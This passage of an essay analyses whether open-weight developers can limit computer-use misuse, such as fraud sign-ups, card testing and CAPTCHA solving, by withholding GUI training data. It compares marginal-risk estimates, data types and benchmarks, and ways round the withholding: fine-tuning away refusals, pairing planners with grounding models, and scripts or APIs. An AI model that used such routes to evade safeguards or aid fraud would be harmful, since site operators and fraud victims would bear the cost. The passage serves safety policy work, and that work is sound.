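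Criminals also switch tools easily. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes actors who combine AI with websites and social media accounts and use different models at different steps. The 2025 report of the same name describes a group that asked ChatGPT about automation that the group could then run through DeepSeek. WPTV quotes Ben Nimmo, who investigates misuse at OpenAI, as telling reporters that these were "new tools to do the same old job". If one model can't operate a browser, such people will probably try another model or go back to scripts.

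### Marginal risk as a calculation

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. For a single kind of abuse, it can be written as:

added harm = N × (p − q) × h + E

N is the number of attempts, p is the success rate with the new model, q is the success rate with the best alternative, and h is the average harm per success. E is the harm from people whom the new model enables to act for the first time. Without it they would do nothing, so all of their successes count.

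Suppose people make 10,000 attempts at some fraud. The new model succeeds 60% of the time and the best alternative 54%. Without newcomers, the release adds 10,000 × (0.60 − 0.54) = 600 successes. If there is no alternative, q is zero and the release adds 6,000. If each success costs the victim $20, the added harm is $12,000 with the alternative and $120,000 without it. If newcomers make another 500 attempts, also at 60%, they add 300 successes, which raises the total with the alternative from 600 to 900.

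An estimate of the misuse that withholding prevents should account for abusers switching to another model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that abusers make 10,000 attempts and that withholding GUI data lowers the model's success rate from 60% to 20%. The abusers would switch to an alternative with a 54% success rate, so withholding would prevent 600 successes, plus any by newcomers whom the stronger model would have attracted. A common mistake is to compare only the model's own two success rates, which gives 4,000. If outsiders then restored the model to 58%, the 600 would fall to 200.

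The formula's result also depends on how much the model costs to run. If the new model is so cheap that the same people make 20,000 attempts instead of 10,000, they succeed 12,000 times, compared with 5,400 without the release. The release adds 6,600 successes, eleven times as many as before, although the success rates haven't changed. A small, fast open model that runs on a home computer could therefore add more harm than a stronger model that is expensive to run.

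For a real release, q is the easiest part to estimate, at least roughly. Anyone can download Kimi K2.6, which completes 73.1% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified. If fraud attempts succeeded at the same rate as benchmark tasks, a new open model that scored 80% would add about 690 successes per 10,000 attempts. Compared with the best OpenCUA model, which scored 45.0% in 2025, it would have added 3,500, so the same decision to withhold would have prevented about five times as much misuse then as now.

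Those benchmark scores are a crude proxy, because OSWorld does not include CAPTCHAs, blocked addresses or fraud checks. For bulk sign-ups, the right alternative may be the scripts and paid solvers in Anthropic's case rather than another model. A closed agent is a weaker alternative than its score suggests, because its developer can ban an abuser halfway through. E is the hardest quantity to estimate. People who can program can already use a script, so the newcomers would mostly be people who can't program, and none of the tests above counted them.

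### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab used a marginal-risk test when it decided to release Inkling and Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither model was the most capable available, so the main issue was whether their weights would add material risk beyond existing open models. The company also considered whether Inkling's image and audio handling, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. These considerations correspond roughly to the cost of attempts and the newcomers in the formula.

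The evidence came from three kinds of tests:

- The company's internal tests covered biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks, then general misuse, including harmful behaviour with tools, and finally harmful prompts in text, images and audio. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models.
- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
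- The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no new help compared with existing open models.

Thinking Machines concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. For weapons and hacking, it based that conclusion on a direct comparison with models people could already download. The fine-tuning test supports the conclusion much more strongly than a test of refusals alone would.

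The company describes no comparison for computer use. It mentions no test of whether Inkling can open accounts, enter card details or operate a GUI at all, and it does not say whether its tool-use tests included browser work. The fine-tuning experiment removed refusals but did not, as described, add new GUI skills. The value of p in the formula is unknown for both the original model and a version retrained on trajectories. The marginal risk may well be small, since Kimi K2.6 was already available when Inkling came out, but that argument depends on Kimi's score rather than on the tests of Inkling.

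### When every developer points to the others

Many releases can each pass a test like this and together do a lot of harm. Suppose ten developers release open models one after another. The first model succeeds at some fraud 6% of the time, and each later model is six percentage points better, up to 60%. Each developer can say that its own release adds only 600 successes per 10,000 attempts. Together the releases add 6,000, the same number a single 60% model would add if no other model were available. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so the baseline never goes back down.

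The calculation is still correct about what one developer can achieve alone. If the tenth developer withholds GUI data, it prevents 600 of the 6,000 successes. Crediting it with preventing all 6,000 would overstate the effect of withholding tenfold.

Thinking Machines accepts part of the objection. It calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous ability "important but not sufficient", and expects to change its approach as its own models get closer to that frontier. This addresses the leading developer, which cannot justify a release by citing other models that are already as capable, but not the cumulative effect of many developers just behind it each making a small advance. The company also does not say what change in ability should make it pause.

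One remedy would be to measure every release against a fixed baseline, such as the best open model on a certain date, so that small improvements across releases add up. Developers could also estimate how much misuse they would prevent by all withholding the data. Either approach would have been more useful before capable open agents existed. Even if every developer stopped adding GUI data tomorrow, people would still have Kimi K2.6, which leaves only about 27 percentage points to gain on tasks like those in OSWorld-Verified.

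## Choosing which data to leave out

The best data to leave out helps abusers a lot and everyone else very little. Types of GUI data differ in both respects. *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a large open collection that covers six operating systems and has 471,000 examples of screen understanding, 17.1 million grounding examples and 19,000 trajectories. Grounding examples are the most numerous because programs can generate them automatically, whereas a person or program has to work through the steps of a task to produce a trajectory.

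### Screen descriptions and text reading

These examples pair a screenshot with a description, or with a question and its answer. The ones in ScaleCUA teach a model to read the text in a marked region, explain what an icon does, summarise a page and describe what changed between two screenshots, but they don't teach it where to click.

Screen descriptions mostly enter at mid-training. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, breaks down that stage for a family of open agents for phones and websites. The stage used 10 billion tokens from more than 30 datasets. Detailed perception of screens made up 20.8%, questions about interfaces 22.1% and grounding 24.8%, which leaves about a third for navigation and reasoning. A developer that dropped the whole stage would remove a lot of training in reading screens along with the training in clicking.

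Of all the types of GUI data, examples that teach a model to read screens are the least worth withholding. Leaving them out would hurt many harmless uses, such as reading the error message in a customer's screenshot, extracting figures from a scanned form, or describing an unlabeled icon to a blind person. It probably wouldn't reduce abuse much, since the model would still learn to read from other material. Reading alone also doesn't make a capable agent. In Liu and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 53.5% of the hardest questions about screen content but completed only 10.1% of OSWorld tasks.

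### Grounding pairs

In ScaleCUA, the answer in a grounding pair can be a point on the screen, a box around the element, or an action such as a click at certain coordinates. ScaleCUA builds both these pairs and its descriptions from the same annotated screenshots. A developer could therefore drop questions like "Where is the Save button?" and still use the screenshots for questions like "What does this button do?"

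Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison that gives an idea of how much grounding matters. GPT-4o first controlled the computer alone. In the other setup, GPT-4o chose each step and described the target in words, and a small model from the project, ScaleCUA-7B, found the target on the screen. These are the shares of tasks completed within 50 steps:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with ScaleCUA-7B |
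|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (Linux) | 10.1% | 28.1% |
| WindowsAgentArena | 3.5% | 36.6% |
| WebArena-Lite-v2 (websites) | 3.3% | 35.1% |

GPT-4o did the planning both times, so better pointing probably explains most of the gain. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result makes grounding data the strongest candidate for withholding among the broad types. The result also shows a weakness in withholding it, because an abuser can connect a small open grounding model to any good planner without retraining either one.

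Someone who can't use a mouse might control a computer by saying "click the second Edit button", but a model without grounding can't carry out that command. It also can't check whether a button still works after a redesign, or highlight the next control for a person learning a program. It could still do most document work.

Some grounding data also teaches a model when not to click. Ant Group trained UI-Venus-1.5 to answer with the impossible position (-1, -1) when the requested element isn't on the screen. If a model is trained without such examples but can still click a little, it may press the wrong button for an honest user.

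Leaving out only part of the grounding data would achieve little. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on half of their data already had competitive accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, the grounding test with very small targets. The developer also has to exclude grounding from both mid-training and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a checker rewards the model if its point lands inside the right box.

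### Trajectories

Trajectories teach a model to choose the next step and complete a task. Developers can also use them before supervised fine-tuning. Ant Group, for example, added more than 30,000 verified recordings from real devices to its mid-training data.

ScaleCUA suggests that excluding only recordings of complete, purposeful tasks would leave useful training data in place. Human experts recorded about 4,000 of ScaleCUA's trajectories while pursuing a goal, and a program generated the other 15,000 by clicking through menus and pages at random. When Liu and colleagues added the random recordings to public training data, a small model's score rose from 8.4% to 14.3% on WebArena-Lite-v2, though only from 7.9% to 8.5% on OSWorld. Automated software tests that click through every menu produce similar recordings, which contain nothing that would trigger a filter for fraud or even for "tasks".

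*GUI-CIDER* (Wu, Han et al., 2026) argues that trajectories are an inefficient way to teach GUI knowledge. A recording might show that tapping a plus sign was correct, but it doesn't explain that the plus sign adds a task to a list. The model has to work this out from the action labels or the rewards, and it may just memorise the sequence. Wu and colleagues therefore had a strong model turn recordings into plain text describing each screen, the action, its effect and the reason for it. They used this text for mid-training, before any fine-tuning on actions.

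If explicit knowledge were the main thing an agent lacked, withholding data from post-training would miss the important part. The project's own results point the other way. They give the share of steps an 8-billion-parameter model got right on three sets of recorded phone tasks:

| Training | AITZ | AndroidControl | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 40.8% | 52.5% | 44.2% |
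| Explanatory text only | 42.1% | 54.1% | 48.6% |
| Trajectories only | 58.2% | 65.3% | 71.7% |
| Text, then trajectories | 60.3% | 66.8% | 73.4% |

The explanatory text added one to four percentage points, while the trajectories added 13 to 28. Both drew on the same collections of recordings, so the comparison is fairly clean. Post-training may well teach GUI knowledge indirectly, as Wu and colleagues argue, but it is still far more effective than the explanations at teaching the model to act.

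A developer could leave out trajectories and keep grounding data, so that the model can still carry out single voice commands. Customers would then lose much of what they buy computer use for, such as moving orders between two old programs or testing a whole sign-up process before launch. To limit misuse, it would probably be better to leave out grounding data and keep trajectories, because the likely abuses are short, and a model that plans well from its training on code may not need trajectories to complete them.

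### Reinforcement-learning environments

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own trajectories. A developer that removes every recording of GUI use but keeps a browser environment has therefore withheld much less than it seems. Filtering stored data can't catch the new trajectories, because they don't exist until training begins.

Ant Group's results for the 8-billion-parameter version of UI-Venus-1.5 separate the contribution of each stage. ScreenSpot-Pro measures grounding, and AndroidWorld measures complete tasks in phone apps:

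| Stage | ScreenSpot-Pro | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| After mid-training | 63.1% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on recorded steps | 70.0% | 63.5% |
| After reinforcement learning in live apps | – | 72.7% |

Mid-training contributed more to pointing, and the two rounds of reinforcement learning contributed more to finishing tasks. Live practice was important because further training on recorded steps kept raising the share of correct single steps, but the share of completed tasks peaked and then fell. The starting model was already a fair agent, so the table can't show how well reinforcement learning would work on a model with no GUI training. Ant Group says it used mid-training because a model without basic GUI knowledge rarely succeeds during practice, which leaves little to reward. Excluding the earlier GUI data should therefore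 make any later practice less productive.

Training environments are much easier to exclude than web data, because the developer builds or buys each one and can keep a list. The decision is harder when an environment also serves another purpose. For example, a coding agent may open the web page it has just written, click the buttons and look at the result. Removing that environment makes the model worse at testing its own software, but keeping it gives the model practice at GUI skills such as filling in forms.

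### Logins, payments and CAPTCHAs

A narrower option is to keep ordinary GUI data and leave out the tasks closest to abuse. Ai2 left out logins and payments, which left most of the relevant skill in place. The loss of reliability could easily hurt honest users more than abusers, who can tolerate failures. A shop couldn't rely on the agent to test its checkout, and a person with limited use of their hands would have to finish each purchase without it.

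CAPTCHA data is a better choice to leave out because CAPTCHAs require unusual actions that rarely come up in office work, such as rotating a picture until it is upright or clicking symbols in a certain order.

Ant Group made the opposite choice for its next model, described in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026). It wrote a program that generates 70 types of CAPTCHA and places them in realistic web pages and phone screens. The program stores each puzzle's hidden state, so it can supply the correct answer and mouse actions without human labelling. Ant Group used the examples in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It gives three reasons: agents encounter CAPTCHAs when logging in or registering, CAPTCHAs were blocking the collection of other training data, and the puzzles provide practice in precise actions that a program can check.

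The effect was large. VenusBench-CAPTCHA is Ant Group's own test, and NextGen-CAPTCHAs is a harder public one:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | VenusBench-CAPTCHA | NextGen-CAPTCHAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller starting model | 41.8% | 28.3% | 2.8% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 70.8% | 78.1% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the larger starting model | 62.0% | 53.0% | 14.1% |
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 80.5% | 79.9% | 54.5% |
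| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 39.7% | 7.2% |

Kimi K2.6 and UI-Venus-2-9B are about equally good at ordinary computer tasks, but UI-Venus-2-9B solves twice as many CAPTCHAs in Ant Group's test and more than six times as many in a harder one. This suggests that solving CAPTCHAs depends heavily on training for that specific task. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the models differ in other ways and Ant Group did not train a second version of UI-Venus-2-9B without the CAPTCHA data. The tests use screenshots, while real CAPTCHA services may also check mouse movements and network addresses.

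Leaving out CAPTCHA data would have little effect on ordinary use, although blind people, who often can't solve visual puzzles, would lose some help. The benefit is also limited. A model that solves 28.3% of puzzles would get through about 81% of the time if it had five independent tries (1 − 0.717⁵), so the lower score would matter only if websites blocked repeated failures. Account factories already pay commercial services to solve CAPTCHAs. UI-Venus-2 is also available for download and scores higher than Kimi K2.6 on OSWorld-Verified, so a new open model would add much harm only if it were more capable than UI-Venus-2.

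Ant Group instead tried to reduce misuse by changing how the model behaves. On OS-Harm, a test that includes deliberate misuse and hidden malicious instructions, UI-Venus-2-9B acted harmfully in 11.3% of cases, compared with 25.3% for the model it was trained from. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to be less cautious while keeping its ability to solve CAPTCHAs.

### What a filter misses and what it discards

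Developers usually know what is in their post-training datasets, so they can leave out a whole collection of trajectories by name. Pretraining and mid-training data is much more mixed, so they need a filter for it.

Suppose a collection has 10 million samples, of which 1%, or 100,000, are GUI data. The filter catches 95% of the GUI data and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

- It removes 95,000 GUI samples and misses 5,000.
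- It also discards 99,000 harmless samples, which is 1% of the other 9.9 million.

More than half of the 194,000 samples the filter removes are harmless, even though it sounds accurate. This happens because harmless samples outnumber GUI samples by 99 to 1. Its mistakes would also be systematic, and would probably include photographed forms, charts with labelled parts, software manuals and web page source code, which a model needs for reading documents and writing software.

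A developer should measure the filter's miss rate separately for each type of data, because the same number of missed samples can matter more for one type than for another. If the filter missed 5,000 grounding pairs, they would amount to 0.03% of the number in ScaleCUA, but 5,000 full trajectories would be more than human experts recorded for that dataset.

A second check can recover most of the harmless material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for text about biological threats. A keyword list cleared about 92% of documents, and a small language model then judged those with at least two suspicious terms. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

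In the GUI example, suppose a second check restores 90% of the wrongly flagged samples but also lets 2% of the caught GUI samples back in. The harmless losses fall from 99,000 to 9,900, and the missed GUI samples rise from 5,000 to 6,900. The second check is worthwhile if the missed samples are mostly tutorial screenshots, but not if they are trajectories. Keywords would also work less well here than in biology, because "click" and "menu" appear all over the web and a screenshot may contain no distinctive words.

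### Leakage from a teacher model

A developer can remove every GUI recording and still pass on some computer-use skill through synthetic data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model write, label or grade the examples that another model, the "student", learns from. If the teacher can operate a computer, the student may learn part of that ability from those examples.

Open projects deliberately use existing models to write and filter GUI training data. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe the appearance, position and function of screen elements. For UI-Venus-1.5, Ant Group had a large Qwen model score recorded tasks from 0 to 10. The company kept recordings that scored at least 7, sent those with middling scores to a second model for rewriting, and rebuilt or discarded the rest. Repeated rounds raised the share of good recordings from 69.7% to 89.7%.

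A developer that withholds GUI data could do something similar by accident. It might ask its best internal model for 100,000 examples of helpful office advice, and many of the answers would explain which menu to open, which box to tick and what the next window looks like. These answers contain no screenshots or coordinates, so a filter that looks for either would miss them. Wu and colleagues trained on text of the same form. This training raised the share of correct steps by only a few points, but the full corpus was small, at about 100 million tokens.

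Grading is even harder to inspect. In the last training stage of UI-Venus-2, the student attempts a task and specialised teachers rate each piece of its output by how likely they would have been to write it. Training then moves the student towards output the teachers rate highly. The teachers never write a trajectory, so a filter would find no demonstrations. If a developer used this method for general agent training, with a teacher skilled at computer use and a few tasks that involve a browser, it would be teaching the student to operate the browser.

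A teacher model's abilities don't always pass to its students. O'Brien and colleagues point to an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2025), who suppressed unwanted abilities in students of up to 500 million parameters by training them on filtered data with a teacher. The subjects the teacher covers seem to matter more than its other abilities. The developer should therefore filter the teacher's output in the same way as other data, record which model produced each dataset, and search for written instructions as well as images.

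### Evidence from biology and code

Withholding data only works if the model doesn't acquire the ability some other way. Thinking Machines hypothesizes that some dangerous capabilities appear only with training on relevant material, rather than emerging automatically as models become more intelligent. In biology, its example, much of the dangerous knowledge consists of experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work. A model can't deduce these findings, so it has to learn them from particular documents. If so, a developer could remove those documents without much effect on ordinary use.

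The company calls this an open question. A strong enough model might work out what the developer removed, and dangerous knowledge may overlap too much with ordinary technical knowledge to remove one without the other. The company does not apply this argument to computer use.

O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence for the biology case. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, some using all of the data and others using filtered versions. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance on biology related to weapons. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop noticeably.

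The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within a few hundred steps. Their one clear weakness was that they could answer the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative to filtering. The team came mainly from the company AE Studio and included researchers from Anthropic. They added a small separate module to the network for each sensitive subject. Training on text about a subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the rest of the network. Deleting the module afterwards gave roughly the same result as never training on the subject.

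Researchers tested filtering and module deletion on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and measured what the models still knew with a "compute ratio". A ratio of 0.60 means that the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, so a lower ratio means more thorough removal. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both methods removed subjects more thoroughly as the models grew, with little loss on other subjects.

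In one experiment relevant to imperfect filters, the team labelled only half of the training data. With filtering, the unlabelled half counted as ordinary text, and the compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.85, so the model had learned most of what the filter was supposed to keep out. With the modular method, the main network and all the modules trained together on the unlabelled half, and the ratio was 0.60. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

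A developer could label the obvious GUI screenshots and trajectories, let the module absorb similar samples that the labels missed, and delete the module before releasing the weights. The same training run would also produce a full version for the developer's own servers. Roland and colleagues suggest their method for open-weight releases in general, but they tested it only on text and don't know whether the separation survives post-training. That is a serious gap for GUI data because so much GUI ability comes from post-training.

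### Is clicking like knowing a fact?

O'Brien and colleagues propose a limit to their result. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but it has worked poorly for tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which a model can show without any precise knowledge. Operating a GUI doesn't fit well in either group.

Removing GUI data removes a smaller part of what a model could learn from than removing a laboratory protocol, which may appear in only a handful of papers. A model can learn to point at something in an image from photographs, maps and diagrams as well as screenshots, and it can learn where settings menus usually are from sources across the web.

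Missed samples also do more damage in GUI data than in biology data, so a filter that catches 95% may work quite well for biology but be nearly useless for keeping a model from learning to click. If a filter catches the only paper that describes a biology protocol, that protocol is gone from the training data, even if the filter misses other papers. Grounding examples are largely interchangeable, so the 5,000 that remain in the example above teach the same skill as the 95,000 that were removed, only with less practice. Ai2's web agent kept about two-thirds of its score on one benchmark when trained on only 1% of its data.

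One argument for withholding GUI data is that clicking ability is harder to supply in the prompt than factual knowledge. A passage from a paper can give the model a fact it lacks, but a software manual can't make it click accurately. The exception is a text list of page elements, which can make up for the model's difficulty in locating them on the screen.

Neither study tested anything like an agent. O'Brien and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to text models without instruction training, and Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text. Of the latter's subjects, Lisp is the closest to a skill, but predicting the next word of a Lisp program is much easier than writing a program that works. Their models had also learned other programming languages, just as a model without GUI data would still learn to read and plan.

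The GUI results give the hypothesis some support. GPT-4o was a strong general model that could hardly operate a website until it had help with pointing, and Kimi K2.6 is a strong agent that fails most of the harder CAPTCHAs. Some GUI skills apparently need their own training. The case is most convincing for precise pointing and CAPTCHAs, weaker for planning, and weakest for reading the screen. Experiments are needed to measure how much a current model picks up from its other training.

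Resistance to retraining is probably the biology result least likely to carry over to computer use. An outsider has to supply each missing fact to restore a model's knowledge of biology, but can restore clicking by teaching a single skill that works on almost every screen.

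## Testing what the model can do without the data

A developer that leaves out GUI data still has to test what the model can do with a computer. The model may have learned part of the skill from other data. It may also be able to do the same tasks without using a GUI, or a user may connect it to a second model that handles the clicking. A test that ignores any of these possibilities can make withholding look more effective than it is.

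### Transfer from mathematics and code

In *Breaking the Data Barrier*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured how much other kinds of training help a GUI agent. They trained many versions of Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a small open vision model, in two stages. Each version first learned from one of 11 types of data, most of them unrelated to interfaces, usually with 150,000 examples. It then learned from GUI trajectories, about 56,000 samples in total. A separate grounding model did the pointing throughout, so the results mainly reflect planning ability.

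The team tested the versions on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, and on the phone tasks in AndroidWorld. "Progress" is the average share of a task's intermediate goals that the agent reached:

| First-stage data | WebArena, progress | WebArena, completed | AndroidWorld, completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Maths problems in text | 31.9% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
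| Maths problems with images | 30.4% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Predicting the inputs and outputs of code | 29.2% | 9.0% | 14.9% |
| Questions about charts and documents | 24.6% | 6.2% | 15.3% |
| Questions about GUI screenshots | 27.4% | 7.1% | 14.0% |
| Mixture of maths and code (300,000 examples) | 34.3% | 9.5% | 21.2% |

Training on text-only maths improved performance on website tasks more than training on questions about screenshots did. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the starting model had already learned from GUI screenshots. If so, none of these models was free of GUI data to begin with. The paper's summary gives the mixture's gain on WebArena as 8.0 points, but that figure measures progress on tasks, and the share of tasks completed rose by only 3.3 points. Another table in the paper lists the text-maths version at 8.5% on WebArena instead of 10.9%, so I would not read much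 into differences of two or three points there.

The study shows that a model that has learned to reason learns more from the same GUI recordings. It doesn't show that maths and code can produce a GUI agent on their own, because every version also trained on GUI trajectories. Zhang and colleagues mixed some of these into the first stage to keep training stable, so some of the improvement in the table may come from seeing the trajectories more often. When they left them out of that stage, the text-maths version scored 9.0% on AndroidWorld, no better than the version with no maths, though the version trained on maths with images kept most of its gain, at 14.9%. A developer that withholds GUI data will still train heavily on maths and code, which probably makes the ability easier for outsiders to restore.

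### General models with little GUI training

Older general models give a better idea of what a model can do without much GUI training. Sun said in a 2026 talk, *Towards Generalist Computer-using Agents*, that most vision-language models saw few GUI screenshots in pretraining. The usual example is GPT-4o, released in 2024, which Sun reports scored 5% on OSWorld. In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 11.2% for GPT-4o when it could use only the GUI, so the program around the model can by itself double the score. They also list scores for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open vision model, of 8.8% on OSWorld and 5.0% on the corrected version of the benchmark.

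Even these scores may overstate how well the models can use a computer. Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of OSWorld tasks are impossible by design, and the correct response is to report that they can't be done. A model could therefore score about 8% by declaring every task impossible, without using the GUI at all.

The same family of models scores much higher on grounding. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 88.8% on ScreenSpot v2 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 91.3% for the 32-billion version. UI-TARS-7B, which ByteDance trained specifically for GUIs, scored 91.6%. Models in this family could find ordinary buttons in a screenshot, yet even the largest could hardly finish a task. A developer that ran only one of these tests would conclude that withholding had failed if it chose grounding, or succeeded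 if it chose whole tasks.

These models are also much weaker planners than current ones. A 2026 model trained without GUI data might do considerably better than GPT-4o, because it would be better at working out what to try next and noticing when a click had missed. No developer seems to have published a score for such a model.

### Control without screenshots

A browser keeps each web page as a tree of text elements. It can also produce an accessibility tree, a simplified version for the screen readers that blind people use. An agent can receive a line such as "14: button, Create account" and answer "click 14" without needing coordinates or an image.

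A model can attempt tasks on websites without accepting images. *RADAR* (2026), a study of how well AI systems can use websites, had agents navigate sites in different countries to deal with a birth certificate. DeepSeek's model could not take the visual test because its API did not accept images at the time, but it could take the text-based one. A developer could therefore remove every screenshot from the training data and leave the model's ability to use websites through text largely intact.

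*Probe to Act* (2026) describes text-based agents as efficient on clean pages but brittle when a target is purely visual or missing from the page's text. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) lists charts, drawing-based editors and games among the things the accessibility tree leaves out. Sign-up and checkout pages are usually made of ordinary labelled fields, so they are probably easy for these agents.

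An agent can also use a terminal, where it types commands and runs code, or a program's API, which lets other software send it requests directly. The most careful comparison of a terminal with a screen comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*. They gave GPT-5.5 the same OSWorld tasks in two ways. One agent saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. The other never saw an image and worked only through commands and code, including a program that controls the browser. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, ran a similar comparison on 440 desktop tasks, but their command-line agents could change things only through a prepared set of commands for each application. The table shows the best agent of each kind:

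| Test | With the screen | With commands |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, all OSWorld tasks | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Li and colleagues, Chrome tasks | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, all tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, web tasks | 88.2% | 35.3% |

The agents' freedom to write code probably explains much of the disagreement, although the tasks differed too. Someone misusing a model would have the same freedom as the agent in the first test. That agent also needed about half as many steps, 14.3 per task instead of 29.0.

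GPT-5.5 is a strong screen-based agent, though, and what it learned about software from GUI training may have helped it even when it couldn't see the screen. Li and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's own scripts with a model that accepted any route to success, with human checks. For both reasons, 79.1% is an optimistic estimate for a model that never had GUI data. But precise pointing can't have contributed to the score, since the agent never pointed at anything.

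The result fits Epoch AI's review of OSWorld, which found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. On phones, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) found that every command-line agent beat every GUI agent on 45 tasks chosen to favour commands, with the best agent completing 68.9%. *OpenComputer* (2026) found that GUI agents passed more of the 343 tasks that both kinds of agent could attempt, but the command-line agent was faster, at 141 seconds per task against 288 and 622 for the two GUI agents.

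Some tasks do need both the terminal and the screen. Li and colleagues built 114 of them, such as spotting a fault on a visual dashboard and then repairing a configuration file. No model passed more than 3.5% of the tasks using only the terminal or only the screen, while the best system with access to both passed 41.2%. Little of the abuse discussed earlier appears to need both. Opening an account or submitting a payment ends in a filled-in form, which a script can often send.

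### How often agents avoid the interface

Capable agents already choose to work through code, APIs and files without being told to. *OSWORLD 2.0* classified how several models spent their effort on its long tasks. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to these methods, while Claude Opus 4.7 devoted about 37% to them and 37% to the GUI. The figures come from one run per model, so they show which methods the models used, not how well they can use each one. GPT-5.5 did worse when a task's conditions appeared only on the visible page.

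One of those tasks was to order a train ticket. According to Steelman Labs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus placed the order through the site's API without using its pages. Buying something is close to what card testing requires, but the benchmark's websites are copies that its developers run, partly to avoid the blocks that real sites use against bots. A real shop would be more likely to reject an order sent this way.

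Several of the abuses described earlier already work without screenshots. Scripts can open accounts, test stolen card numbers and generate likes. Impersonating a customer mostly requires text. Picture CAPTCHAs are the main obstacle for a model that can't see or point, though paid services can solve them.

Lai and colleagues measured how much APIs can help a model that is bad at clicking. They had a language model write a set of functions for each desktop application, so the agent could call a function instead of navigating menus. GPT-4o's OSWorld score rose from 11.2% to 26.2%. Most of the gain was in office programs (6.2% to 27.9%) and professional software (14.3% to 41.6%), while scores on tasks that span several applications rose little (7.5% to 10.8%). Qwen2.5-14B, a text-only model, scored 15.2% in this system before any GUI training, which was higher than GPT-4o's score with the GUI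 alone.

The team trained two 9-billion-parameter models to use the system. The one that could process images scored 48.9%, and the text-only one scored 48.1%. Images apparently added very little once the agent had another source of information and a good set of functions.

### Pairing a planner with a grounding model

If a task requires clicking on a picture, a user can keep the model as the planner and add a small grounding model, as in the ScaleCUA experiment. The planner writes "click the blue Create account button", and the grounding model returns the button's coordinates.

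Researchers have tried this repeatedly with GPT-4o as the planner. These are OSWorld scores from Sun, Lai and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues:

| Planner | Grounding model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 5% |
| GPT-4o | OS-Atlas-7B | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | Aria-UI | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | Aguvis-72B | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-7B | 27.0% |

The set-ups differ, so not all of the rise from 5% to 27% is due to better grounding. Still, GPT-4o reached a similar score, 28.1%, with the ScaleCUA grounding model. Jedi-7B is a tenth the size of Aguvis-72B and helped more, so grounding data quality may matter more than model size. Xie and colleagues openly released Jedi and its four million training examples.

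Once a planner has help with pointing, its own ability limits how well it does. Lai and colleagues list Agent S2, which combines a general model with specialised ones, at 34.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 41.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sun concluded from the OS-Atlas result that complex reasoning and planning were the next bottleneck. A model released today without GUI data would be a far better planner than any of these, so a pair built around it should score well above 27%, though how far above is unknown.

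Splitting the work between a planner and a grounding model has its own weaknesses. The planner must still read the screen well enough to describe the right button, and two models are slower and more awkward to run than one. The grounding model may also click when the requested element isn't on the screen. Xie and colleagues trained Jedi on over 2.6 million examples of such requests, but it still rarely refused them. The planner then has to detect the mistake from the next screenshot.

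*Building Browser Agents* describes a variant in which the main model doesn't need to see the screen. A separate vision model finds every clickable region in a screenshot and returns a numbered text list, and the main model picks a number, as it would from an accessibility tree. This fills many of the gaps in text-based control, so a developer should test a model with such tools attached even if it can barely read screens on its own.

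### A test to run before release

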